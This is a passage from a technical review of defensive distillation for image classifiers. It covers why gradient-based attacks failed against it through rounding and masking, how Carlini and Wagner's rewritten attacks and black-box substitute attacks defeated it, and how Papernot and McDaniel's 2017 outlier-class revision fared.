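When the correct class's logit leads by between 16.6 and 88, the attacker gets a gradient that looks usable but may be wrong. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong class's logit at a rate of 1. The lead shrinks at a rate of 2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But if the correct class's term in the gradient has rounded to zero, only the fall in the wrong class's logit counts, and the attack darkens the pixel instead.

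Rounding can also affect undistilled networks. The correct class's slope vanishes at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Experiments with targeted and untargeted attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, observed the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks before anyone had explained it. They compared distillation at T = 50 with their own defence, which penalises large input gradients. They trained networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters in many typefaces (notMNIST), and attacked them with both forms of the fast gradient sign method. In the targeted form, they usually tried to make the network misread a digit as the next one up.

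On MNIST and notMNIST, the untargeted attack on the distilled network usually returned the original image. The attack changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it changes nothing when every gradient is exactly zero. The networks classified these images correctly because the images were not adversarial examples. The gradients for the targeted attack did not vanish, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as the other networks.

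Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that the distilled networks had the largest targeted gradients of all, by many orders of magnitude. The factor qᵢ − yᵢ cannot explain this, because its size cannot exceed 1 and was already 0.993 in the example with a lead of 5. The increase must come from steeper logits, although a temperature of 50 is expected to make them only about 50 times steeper.

During training, the untargeted gradient vanished for most images, but a few had such large gradients that the distilled network's average was still the highest of any network's. This second detail fits the formula better. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, the correct class has a probability near 0 and a slope near −1, which combines with steep logits to give a very large gradient.

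To explain the difference, Katzir and Elovici trained a small convolutional network to tell apart two randomly chosen MNIST digits. The network produced only two logits per image, so they could plot each image as a point and see whether an attack moved it across the decision boundary. Every attack they tried on the undistilled network moved most of the points across.

They then distilled the network at T = 30. The points moved away from the origin and lined up where one logit is roughly the negative of the other. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats it in small steps now failed on most images. The targeted versions of both succeeded, as did Carlini and Wagner's attack. JSMA is also targeted, but it failed because it does not follow the gradient of this loss.

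Katzir and Elovici had expected the targeted and untargeted versions to be practically equivalent with two classes, and in exact arithmetic they would have been right. The experiment therefore clearly demonstrates a numerical failure, but it is less informative about how vulnerable the network was, because the results are charts of logits without success rates.

Their explanation uses the formula qᵢ − yᵢ, which gives the slope for each logit. As the training temperature rises, the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so the untargeted slope for its logit approaches 1 − 1 = 0, while the targeted slope for the target's logit approaches 0 − 1 = −1. They conclude that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but inherently unsuitable for stopping targeted ones.

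The paper's verbal description of the targeted case is wrong. It states that the slope approaches zero for the correct class and −1 for any other class. By the paper's own formula, the slope approaches 1 − 0 = +1 for the correct class's logit, −1 for the target's, and zero for all the others. The correction strengthens the paper's argument, since the gradient gives the attacker a direction that both raises the target's logit and lowers the correct class's.

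They also write that distillation typically increases the targeted slope by several orders of magnitude. But if an ordinary network gives the correct class a lead of 5, the slope is already 0.993, so distillation cannot increase it by even 1%. Targeted attacks get through because distillation leaves this part of their gradient almost unchanged.

### One training run instead of two

If the large logits are responsible for the apparent robustness, the second network should be unnecessary. Katzir and Elovici tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training a single network on hard labels at a high temperature and then resetting the temperature to 1. They report that its accuracy and resistance to attack were similar to those of a distilled network, but give no figures. Xuan and colleagues' experiments with single networks, described in the previous section, do give figures and support the same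 conclusion.

This result is stronger than Katzir and Elovici's reason for expecting it. They argue that the distilled network's outputs are almost all zeros and ones, so they contain hardly any information about how the classes are related. That is true at T = 1, but the second network learns from soft labels that the first network produces at temperature T, and these can be much less extreme.

It is unclear how flat the soft labels were in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10 at T = 40, the average top probability was 0.11. If the other nine classes shared the rest equally, the top logit would be ahead by only about 4. A second network that copied such labels would have a similar lead, which is far too small to explain the gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ at T = 100. The flat probabilities may therefore have come from running one ordinarily trained network at different temperatures. If so, there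 is little support for the original suggestion that the defence stops improving because the labels are nearly uniform.

### Untargeted attacks that still work

Every successful targeted attack also achieves the goal of an untargeted attack, which is to make the network misclassify the input. So if targeted attacks succeed against distillation, Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that it gives "complete protection" against untargeted attacks cannot be right. Their proof covers only attacks that increase the cross-entropy loss for the correct class.

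Even those attacks fail only because of limited precision. A lead of 500 gives wrong-class slopes of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which are too small for 32-bit arithmetic but well within the range of 64-bit arithmetic. Higher precision alone would restore part of the gradient, but the correct class's slope would still round to zero in standard code. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax works better, and Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients then no longer vanish.

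*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows that the same remedy works on a network that does not use distillation. The paper tested PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a defended CIFAR-10 network, with the original logits and with logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

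The attacker can also avoid the softmax altogether by increasing

max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

where y is the correct class. This quantity is negative while the network is right and becomes positive as soon as it is wrong. Its slope is +1 for the leading wrong logit and −1 for the correct one, however large the lead. The attack is untargeted, but its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. An extreme enough rescaling could still cause numerical trouble, since multiplying the logits also multiplies this loss.

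Carlini and Wagner had already compared attacks using probabilities with attacks using logits on undistilled MNIST networks. Their targeted attack minimised the difference between the highest score among the other classes and the target's score. With randomly chosen targets, it succeeded 44% of the time when the scores were probabilities and 100% of the time when they were logits. The softmax can therefore hinder an attack even without distillation, and a high training temperature makes the problem much worse.

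Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets with 100 steps of PGD, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. The network classified 79.12% of the images correctly when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.07% when it used the loss on the logits, so nearly half of its apparent robustness depended on the choice of loss. An ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 39.77%.

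### Does blocking targeted attacks prevent learning?

Katzir and Elovici make a much broader claim, that a network cannot block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn. A network learns by following the gradient of its loss, and that gradient has to be large when the network's answer is far from the label. A targeted attacker supplies a wrong label, so the loss and its gradient are large for the same reason. Katzir and Elovici compare this to shuffling the class names and starting to retrain the network. In their view, a network that gave the attacker no gradient could not be trained either.

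The training gradient and the attack gradient share only the factor qᵢ − yᵢ at the logits. Training multiplies this factor by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and an attack multiplies it by their derivatives with respect to the pixels. A network can therefore be sensitive to its weights without being very sensitive to its input.

A nonzero gradient also does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists within the attacker's perturbation limit. Suppose two networks have the same targeted slope at the logits, 0.993, and in both the correct class has a lead of 5 that depends linearly on the pixels. In the first, the absolute slopes of the lead add up to 100 over all the pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 can reduce the lead by 10 and change the answer. In the second, they add up to 20, so changing every pixel by 0.1 can reduce the lead by only 2, which is too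 little to change the answer.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, shows that real networks can learn and still resist many attacks. Yu and colleagues report that one such network classified 91.10% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 65.87% under the ensemble of attacks, again with a budget of 8/255. Switching from the cross-entropy loss to the loss on the logits lowered its accuracy under attack by only 1.26 percentage points, so masking explains little of its robustness. A stronger attack could lower that accuracy further, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that blocking targeted attacks makes learning impossible, because a successful targeted attack on any of these images would count as an error.

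The formula does imply the narrower claim that a defender cannot make the loss gradient vanish for every label while the network is still learning from it. Katzir and Elovici propose training the network first and then obstructing its ability to learn without reducing its accuracy. But that would be gradient masking again, and an attacker could get around it by computing the attack on a substitute network.

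### A single-step attack that still failed

Rounding does not explain one result. Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method at first failed on distilled networks because the gradients were almost always zero. They then divided the logits by T, as they had done for other attacks, but reported that distillation "still remains effective" and that they could not explain why.

The evidence for the puzzling result is a single sentence in Carlini and Wagner's paper. They give no success rate and cite Papernot and McDaniel's report of July 2016, which does not mention dividing the logits. That report put the method's success rate below 1.5% at T = 100, but it describes a network at temperature 1, where vanishing gradients are the obvious explanation for the low success rate. Carlini and Wagner's own distilled MNIST network misclassified about 0.9% of unaltered test images, so an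 attack that left every image unchanged could have scored nearly as high as the one in the report.

The result is also less surprising because they used the targeted form of the method and counted an attempt as successful only if the network chose the intended class. Even on an undistilled MNIST network, and even though they searched for the best step size for each image, this attack reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time and never reached the most difficult one. When they took many smaller steps instead, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for both kinds of target. A single large step depends on the slopes staying roughly the same over the whole distance, and dividing the logits by T does not make a network more linear.

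Ross and Doshi-Velez, whose single-step targeted attack did work on distilled networks, used an easier test. They measured the fall in accuracy, so an image meant to look like a 4 counted as a success for the attack even if the network classified it as a 9. Katzir and Elovici's experiment had only one wrong class, so any error also produced the target class. The difference in scoring could explain much of the disagreement, but the networks and training temperatures differed too. None of these papers includes a test of the single-step attack with divided logits on both distilled and undistilled networks, scored both ways, which would settle the question.

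## Attacks rewritten for the distilled network

The first attack to defeat defensive distillation was a modified version of JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues had used to test the defence. Carlini and Wagner described it in a short paper in July 2016 and presented three stronger, optimisation-based attacks later that year. They started by working out why the original JSMA failed, and the reason depends on whether the attack computes gradients from the logits or from the softmax probabilities.

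### Why JSMA failed

For each pair of pixels, JSMA calculates how brightening both would change the target class's output (α) and the combined output of all the other classes (β). The attack considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the one with the largest value of −αβ. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another with slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9.

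When the slopes come from the logits, β gives all the other classes equal weight. Carlini and Wagner point out that this is a poor guide to the network's answer. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has a probability of practically zero, but if the leading logit falls from 10 to 0, the probabilities can change completely. Suppose changing two pixels would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, and leave the rest alone. The change would make the target more probable, but JSMA rules it out because β is positive.

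Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits about T times larger, but larger logits alone cannot be the cause. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 and −αβ by 10,000 for every pair, so the attack would choose the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also follow a different pattern, perhaps with more variation among the unlikely classes. Such variation is plausible because at a high training temperature even unlikely classes can have enough probability to affect the loss. Neither paper gives a success rate for the logit version on a distilled network, so the size of the effect is unknown.

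The original tests of distillation used the softmax probabilities instead, whose slopes round to zero on a distilled network. If α is zero for every pair, no pair qualifies and the attack stops. Carlini and Wagner say DeepFool fails for the same reason. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image towards the nearest class boundary.

Katzir and Elovici also attribute JSMA's failure to the softmax, but explain it differently. They divide the attack into an untargeted part, which lowers the probability of the correct class, and a targeted part, which raises the probability of the target. They argue that distillation removes the gradient of the untargeted part, so the attack cannot find a suitable pair of pixels.

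Both gradients vanish under the formula in their own appendix, because the slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. The targeted gradient that survives distillation is that of the cross-entropy loss, which JSMA does not use.

Their experiment used only two classes, so there were no unlikely classes to distort β. JSMA still failed, which points to the other cause, the saturated softmax.

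### The repaired JSMA

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to the attack. They divided the logits by the distillation temperature before applying the softmax:

F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T)

They then took the slopes of these probabilities rather than of the logits. Finally, they replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and found that they could apply it to one pixel at a time. The attack changes the pixel p with the largest value of

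2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

where t is the target and the sum includes every class.

Dividing the logits by T restores the slopes without changing the network's decisions. With logits of 400, 200 and 0, the second class's probability has a slope of about 10⁻⁸⁷ with respect to its own logit. Dividing the logits by 100 gives 4, 2 and 0, and the slope becomes 0.001. The order of the classes stays the same, so if the attacker's rescaled copy assigns an image to the target class, the real network at T = 1 does too. The attacker does not need to know T, because anyone with the weights can inspect the logits and choose a suitable divisor.

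The new selection rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Probabilities always sum to one, so their slopes with respect to any pixel sum to zero, and the rule's second term disappears. A pixel that raises the target's probability must also lower the combined probability of the other classes, so it meets both of JSMA's conditions by itself and the attack no longer needs pairs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels but about 307,000 pairs of pixels, so the search is much faster.

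On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached the target class 96.4% of the time and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.6% of the image. Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that the attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that comparing this with the result for the distilled network is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to work well on distilled networks. A fairer comparison uses the attack that suits each network. The original JSMA succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on Papernot and colleagues' undistilled MNIST network, almost the same as the modified attack's 96.4% on the distilled one. These figures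 suggest that distillation did not make the network more secure, but they do not show that it made the network easier to attack.

### An objective based on two logits

JSMA commits to one choice of pixels at a time. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change δ that makes the network output the target class t, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An optimiser cannot handle the condition "the network outputs t" directly, because the output class changes in jumps. They therefore replaced it with a smoother function f that is zero or negative only when the network chooses t. The best of the seven functions they tried led to this one:

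f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target should finish. It was 0 in the direct attacks on distilled networks, and higher values produce the high-confidence examples that Carlini and Wagner used for transfer attacks. The L2 attack then minimises

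‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where c balances the size of the change against progress towards the target.

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) explains why this works when some other attacks on logits fail. Only two logits matter at any moment, so changes among the unlikely classes have no effect. The overall size of the logits does not matter much either. If distillation makes every logit 83 times larger, f also becomes 83 times larger, and dividing c by 83 restores the original optimisation problem.

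Take a distilled network with logits of 400, 200 and 0, where the first class is correct and the second is the target. At the start, f = 400 − 200 = 200. Suppose the attacker can change two pixels. Brightening pixel A lowers the first logit at a rate of 300 and raises the second at a rate of 200, so the slope of f is −500. Brightening pixel B raises the first logit at a rate of 200 and does not affect the second, so the slope is +200. The distance term has no slope yet because δ is zero. With c = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the first step of gradient descent is

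pixel A: −0.01 × 0.01 × (−500) = +0.05

pixel B: −0.01 × 0.01 × 200 = −0.02

This lowers f by 500 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.02 = 29, to 171. At the next step, the distance term pulls both pixels back towards their original values, but its slopes are only 0.1 and −0.04, compared with −5 and 2 for the other term. If the slopes of the logits stay constant, the two leading logits become equal when A has risen by 0.345 and B has fallen by 0.138.

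### Choosing the constant and keeping pixels in range

Whether the attack succeeds depends on c. In the example, if c is 0.001, the two terms balance when A has risen by 0.25 and B has fallen by 0.10, but f is still 55, so the attack fails. The smallest c that works is about 0.00138. For an undistilled network with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and slopes 100 times smaller, the smallest c is 0.138, and the change to the image is the same.

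In a real network, the slopes change as the image changes. If c is too large, the early steps lower f as fast as possible, almost regardless of distance, and the final change can be larger than necessary. On an undistilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though the changes were larger.

They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. By default, the published code starts at c = 0.001 and takes nine search steps, each with 1,000 rounds of optimisation, according to *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017).

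A fixed c works less well when f depends on probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight path from an original image to an adversarial example. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat near the original image and steep near the class boundary. A c large enough to start the search is much too large by the end. For one objective based on the target's probability, the average c was a million.

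The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the image from where the optimiser left it. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions: once a pixel's underlying value goes well above 1, small changes to it have no effect, so its slope is zero and the optimiser has no reason to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by introducing a new variable wᵢ for each pixel:

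xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so wᵢ can take any value without pushing the pixel out of range. A value of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a value of 2 gives 0.98. Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts w instead of the pixels. When it finishes, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels a digital image can store. If the rounding makes the result worse, the attack tries neighbouring levels one pixel at a time.

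The change of variables was not essential. With a logit objective on MNIST and random targets, the average distortion was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The choice of objective could matter more, since using cross-entropy loss with the change of variables raised the average to 4.35.

### Versions for L0 and L∞

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because the number of changed pixels has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner instead first run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. They multiply each pixel's change by the slope of f at that pixel to estimate how much it contributed. They then fix the pixel that contributed least at its original value and run the L2 attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the L2 attack fails, which leaves a small set of pixels that are enough to fool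 the network.

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds more, the opposite of the new L0 attack. On an undistilled MNIST network with random targets, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels, while JSMA changed 56 when it used logits and 45 when it used probabilities.

L∞ presents a different problem, since it depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a penalty on L∞ pushes down the first and ignores the second, which may then grow until it is the larger one. The optimiser can alternate between them without making progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

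c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With the threshold τ at 0.40, the penalties for the two pixels are 0.10 and 0.09, so the optimiser reduces both. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. The attack stops when it can no longer meet the threshold.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the original experiments and distilled them at T = 100. All three attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both the distilled and the undistilled networks. They counted any image that reached the target class as a success, however large the change, so the distances are more informative than the success rates. With randomly chosen targets, the average distances were:

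| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". This is fair on MNIST, where the distances grew by only 12% to 25%. The choice of attack made a much bigger difference than the defence. The new L0 attack changed 19 pixels on the distilled network, less than half as many as JSMA changed on the undistilled one.

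On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose by 82% and the average L∞ distance by 77%. Carlini and Wagner describe their L∞ attack as performing about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks, which does not fit the 77% increase. The L2 distance rose for the easiest target class, from 0.17 to 0.36, and for the hardest, from 0.51 to 0.92, as well as for random targets.

These increases are not negligible, but they provide little security. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, an L2 distance of 0.60 is a typical change of about 0.011 per value, or less than 3 brightness levels out of 255. Without distillation, the typical change was about 1.5 levels. Both changes are small enough for an attacker who only needs the image to look normal. The larger distances also do not prove that the nearest adversarial example is further away, because the attack may be worse at finding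 it on a distilled network.

### The effect of temperature

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original experiments, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose. But the average distance between the original images and the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They concluded that a higher temperature does not make a network more robust and only causes existing attacks to fail more often.

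They reported this experiment only for MNIST. Chen and colleagues later ran the same L2 attack on networks distilled at eleven temperatures for both datasets. It succeeded on at least 99.9% of images with random targets, and some of the average L2 distances were:

| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.445 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 0.534 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 0.559 |
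| 70 | 1.96 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.614 |

The MNIST distances go up and down without a clear trend, which broadly agrees with Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the distance rises by 72% between T = 1 and T = 100. Across all eleven temperatures, the correlation between temperature and distance is about 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.46 for MNIST. Chen and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the variation is chance, but the rise on CIFAR-10 closely matches the increase Carlini and Wagner measured at T = 100.

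Temperature therefore seems to have some effect on CIFAR-10, but a much smaller one than the first tests suggested. As T rose from 1 to 20, JSMA's success rate in those tests fell by four-fifths, while the distance found by the L2 attack increased by only about half.

Overfitting might explain the difference between the datasets, though none of these experiments tests that explanation. Carlini and Wagner's undistilled CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones, so distillation had more overfitting to reduce than on MNIST.

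### Later attacks on distilled networks

Chen and colleagues proposed EAD, an attack that adds a penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 objective equal to β times the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. At each step, the attack resets any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and reduces larger changes by β. This tends to concentrate the changes in fewer pixels. Setting β to zero gives Carlini and Wagner's objective.

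EAD also succeeded at every temperature, and its results support the finding that distilled CIFAR-10 networks need larger changes. When EAD selected examples by both penalties together, the average L1 distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.5 at T = 1 to 15.0 at T = 100. EAD uses neither the tanh variable nor Adam, so those parts of Carlini and Wagner's method probably did not cause the increase. But both attacks use the same logit objective and the same kind of search for c, so they could still share a weakness.

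Liu and colleagues removed the distance penalty. Their attack sets a maximum change for every pixel and uses a tanh variable to stay within it, so it only has to minimise f, without searching for c. It took 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.18 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. To succeed almost every time, it needed a limit of about 9 brightness levels on distilled CIFAR-10 networks and 7 on undistilled ones, so distillation raised the required limit by only about 30%.

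Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who can see the output probabilities but not the logits. In exact arithmetic, this attacker loses nothing, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

log qᵢ − log qⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The attacker can therefore use the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits in f. But with a distilled network, the smaller probabilities often round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Liu and colleagues added a small constant to each probability to avoid this, and also added random noise to the image at every step. At T = 5, the noise raised the success rate from about 20% to more than 85%.

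At T = 100, the attack still reached its target in only 35% or 26.6% of attempts (the paper gives both figures). High-temperature distillation can therefore hinder an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities and attacks the network directly. Liu and colleagues had more success when they computed adversarial examples on a network distilled at a lower temperature.

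## Attacks carried over from other networks, and attempts to repair distillation

A transfer attack avoids the problem of vanishing gradients by using the gradients of a different network. An ordinary network trained for the same task tends to have usable gradients and to draw class boundaries similar to the distilled network's, so a change to an input that fools the ordinary network often fools the distilled one too.

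Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. In the direction that reduces it fastest, the distilled network's lead falls by 5,000 per unit of distance, so its answer changes after 0.1. The attacker cannot calculate that direction, so they use the best direction for the ordinary network. There the ordinary network's lead falls by 50 per unit and the distilled network's by 3,000, so the distilled network's answer changes after 0.167. How much this distance exceeds 0.1 depends on how well the two networks' directions agree, not on the size of the logits.

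### A substitute trained on the network's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues showed that the attacker needs neither the training data nor the output probabilities. Their attacker submits images to the target network, sees only the class it chooses, and trains a substitute on those answers. The steps are:

1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit, and choose an architecture that suits the task.
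2. Submit the images to the target network and record its answers.
3. Train the substitute on the images and answers.
4. For each image, compute the slopes of the substitute's output for the recorded class. Shift every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of its slope, and add the resulting image to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then run a standard attack on the substitute.

Step 4 doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's outputs there are most useful for locating its boundaries. Substitutes trained on images chosen using random noise instead failed to learn.

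The researchers tested the attack on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images, and it reached 81.20% accuracy. They trained another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, and it reached 67.00%. They then used the fast gradient sign method, with a change of 0.3 per pixel, to make adversarial examples from each substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. A substitute can therefore be much less accurate than its target and still be useful to an attacker.

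The attack can also work with fewer queries. Against a classifier trained by Amazon's service, it succeeded 96.78% of the time with 6,400 queries. A refined version, which extended only a random sample of the images in later rounds, succeeded 95.68% of the time with 2,000 queries.

These services did not offer defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on the distilled networks, as Papernot and McDaniel also found in 2016, but it succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on a substitute network. They plotted these results without giving exact rates, but the comparison is strong evidence of gradient masking, because the same simple attack succeeded or failed depending on which network's gradients it used. The attack was not adaptive, and the attacker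 did not need to know that the defender had used distillation.

The same paper shows that transfer attacks do not always succeed. Papernot and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. When the training examples were changed by 0.15 per pixel, an attack of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time directly and 38.54% of the time through a substitute. When they were changed by 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. Although the networks were tested only against the single-step attack they had trained on, the substitute succeeded far less often against them than against distillation.

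### Examples with a confidence margin

An attack that stops as soon as the first network misclassifies the image leaves it just across that network's boundary, and the second network's boundary may be slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner therefore increased κ, the constant in their objective that sets how far the target class's logit must lead. In the example at the start of this section, the attacker has to move the image by 0.167 to fool the distilled network, and at that distance the wrong class leads by 3.3 in the ordinary network. Setting κ to 3.4 when attacking the ordinary network would therefore be enough to fool both.

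They first tested this with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, and then levelled off near 100%. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. The examples still transferred, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, the highest value they tested.

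Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder. A margin of 40 is much larger than the usual gap between the top two logits in Carlini and Wagner's undistilled network, whose logits had a mean L1 norm of 5.8. A higher margin generally requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner report success rates for the transfer test but no distances, so it is unclear how visible the changes were at κ = 40.

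Carlini and Wagner concluded that any robust defence must break transferability, because otherwise an attacker could build adversarial examples on an easier network and use them against the defended one. This holds only if the size of the change is limited, since even a robust network will misclassify an image that has changed enough. Stopping transfer from one ordinary network is also not enough, because another substitute might have decision boundaries closer to those of the defended network.

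### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel revised defensive distillation in 2017 to address transfer attacks and gradient masking. The revised method trains the second network to reject unfamiliar images by assigning them to an extra "outlier" class. It relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons and is normally used to reduce overfitting during training.

The defender first trains a network on hard labels at T = 1. With dropout still on, the defender then runs each training image through the network N times and records the logits. They vary because different neurons are missing each time, and the amount of variation serves as a measure of uncertainty:

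σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ − z̄ⱼ)²

Here zⱼᵐ is the logit for class j on pass m, and z̄ⱼ is its average over all passes. For example, if three passes give two-class logits of (4, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), the averages are 3 and 1, and σ is (2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.33.

Next, the defender gives each training image a new label:

- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max
- every other class: 0

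σ_max is the highest uncertainty of any training image, and Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9. If σ_max is 4, the image in the example gets a label of 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so training teaches the second network to reject it.

Unlike the original soft labels, these labels give zero to every wrong digit, so the second network no longer learns that a badly written 7 resembles a 1. It receives only one number per image from the first network. The original argument for distillation, that probabilities for similar classes make a network more robust, therefore no longer applies.

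The second network also trains at T = 1, with an extra term in its loss to counter small adversarial changes:

−γ · max( maxⱼ≠ₗ,ₙ zⱼ − zₗ , κ )

Here l is the correct class, n is the outlier class, γ is 0.0005 and κ is 40. The formula probably contains a sign error. As printed, the term is constant unless a wrong class leads by more than 40, in which case minimising the loss would increase that lead. The intended term was probably +γ · max(…, −κ), which lowers the loss as the correct class's lead grows, up to a lead of 40.

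That version could bring back some gradient masking even at T = 1, because rounding removes part of the gradient well before the lead reaches 40. Papernot and McDaniel do not report the size of the logits, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### How well the revision worked

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revised method on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28% and rejected fewer than 1% of legitimate images. They attacked the network with the fast gradient method, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. They counted an attack as failed if the network output either the correct digit or the outlier class.

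Without the defence, the three attacks succeeded on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the images. The revised network correctly handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples when their L2 distance was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of 1.76 on an undistilled MNIST network, so the revised network's result would be a considerable improvement if it held against stronger attacks. But the optimisation attack could still evade the defence with a confidence margin between 2 and 2.5.

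Papernot and McDaniel also computed adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some with the defence and some without. These examples succeeded about as often as the direct attacks, which they took as evidence that the revised method was less likely to mask gradients. That inference is reasonable, because the original method did far worse against transferred examples than against direct ones. They called their evaluation preliminary.

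None of the three attacks was designed for the outlier class. The fast gradient method appears to have been untargeted, so it climbed the loss for the correct digit. Moving the image into the outlier class raises that loss too, but counts as a success for the defence. An adaptive attacker would instead increase

maxᵢ≠ₗ,ₙ zᵢ − max(zₗ, zₙ)

which becomes positive only when a wrong digit beats both the correct digit and the outlier class. Carlini and Wagner's objective already comes close to this if it includes the outlier logit, because it compares the target with every other class. This may help explain why the optimisation attack could still get through.

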